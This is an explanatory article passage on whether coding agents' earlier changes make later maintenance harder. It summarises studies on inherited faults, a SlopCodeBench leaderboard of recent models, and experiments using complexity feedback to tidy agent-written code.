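Later changes could fail because the agent's earlier code is badly organised or because it is wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these causes using 100 series of three successive changes from 50 real projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of its own.

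In one series, from a library that reads lists of code changes, the agent's code for the first change split the input into lines incorrectly. The agent completed the next change when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

Across 1,996 such pairs, agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of attempts from those ended with all tests passing. That figure is low partly because the tests were hidden and nobody asked the agent to repair old faults.

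When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' (confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from inherited faults, which is consistent with the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench. But each series had only three changes, and the developers' version of a typical change was 17 lines long, so the experiment would not show disorder that takes dozens of changes to build up.

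### The models of late 2026

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the 36 problems, includes several recent models. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Stages solved | Passing the new tests | Passing the core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 | $2.53 |
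| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

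GPT-6 Astra had the best result, solving 32 of 196 stages (16.3%). That is less than one stage for each of the 36 problems on average, so even this model typically makes a lasting mistake very early. It solved only three more stages than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

Verbosity has fallen a lot and core results have improved, but erosion has not fallen consistently. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have the same erosion as Opus 4.5. Both produced cleaner code at higher effort, but they cost three to four times as much to run and did not clearly solve more stages.

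The leaderboard averages over whole runs, so it can't show whether code still gets worse from stage to stage at the same rate. In a separate experiment, smaller models of the same generation still finished with heavily eroded code. Erosion ended at 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, even though both got regular reminders about code quality.

### Tidying between stages

A person or a second agent could clean up the code between stages, although SlopCodeBench does not allow this. A general request to tidy the code does little. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) repeatedly asked agents to restructure code, but only 7% to 21% of the resulting changes were real restructuring, such as moving or merging functions. The agents added more than they consolidated, and sometimes undid and redid their own edits. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent given a basic request typically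 stopped after one round of edits, often mostly renaming. When it had a tool that scored the code after each edit, the agent broke up large functions and continued editing.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) built such measurements into the loop. Whenever an agent changed code, the harness listed any changed function with complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify it. A comparison group got equally frequent reminders without measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the measurements cut final erosion to almost zero for all four models tested, including GPT-6 Luna, and kept it at or below 0.022 at every stage. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminders alone lowered erosion by 0.38, to 0.05. Instructions at the start of each stage had only delayed the decline, so the frequency of feedback probably matters.

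Much of this improvement came from splitting functions, which lowers erosion even if the program keeps the same number of branches. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into their callers, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models. The total number of branches fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real.

The cleaner programs were no more correct. Agents given reports on both complexity and test coverage passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests on average (interval −3.6 to +0.1). This is what we would expect from the evidence on inherited faults, since splitting the server's validation code into neat functions would not make it accept a number for a .json file.

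A second agent would therefore help more by looking for wrong behaviour than by tidying the code. Rerunning the old tests would have exposed the 28 failures in the backup program if the agent had written tests for those cases. It would not have exposed the server's wrong check, because the agent's own tests would probably share the misreading. Somebody has to compare the program with the specification again to find that kind of error. Orlanski advises people to do this in the first two or three stages, checking which inputs the program accepts and which errors it returns, before later code depends on those decisions. Each review is an intervention, but a few early ones take less work than supervising the whole run.

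Tidying is still worthwhile if people have to read the code, because maintainers in METR's study rejected working changes for poor quality. It may also help agents on much larger programs. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to stay correct for longer as codebases reach millions of lines, but no current benchmark extends a program far enough to test this. They propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests, to compare the cost and correctness of each change in code written with and without the feedback.
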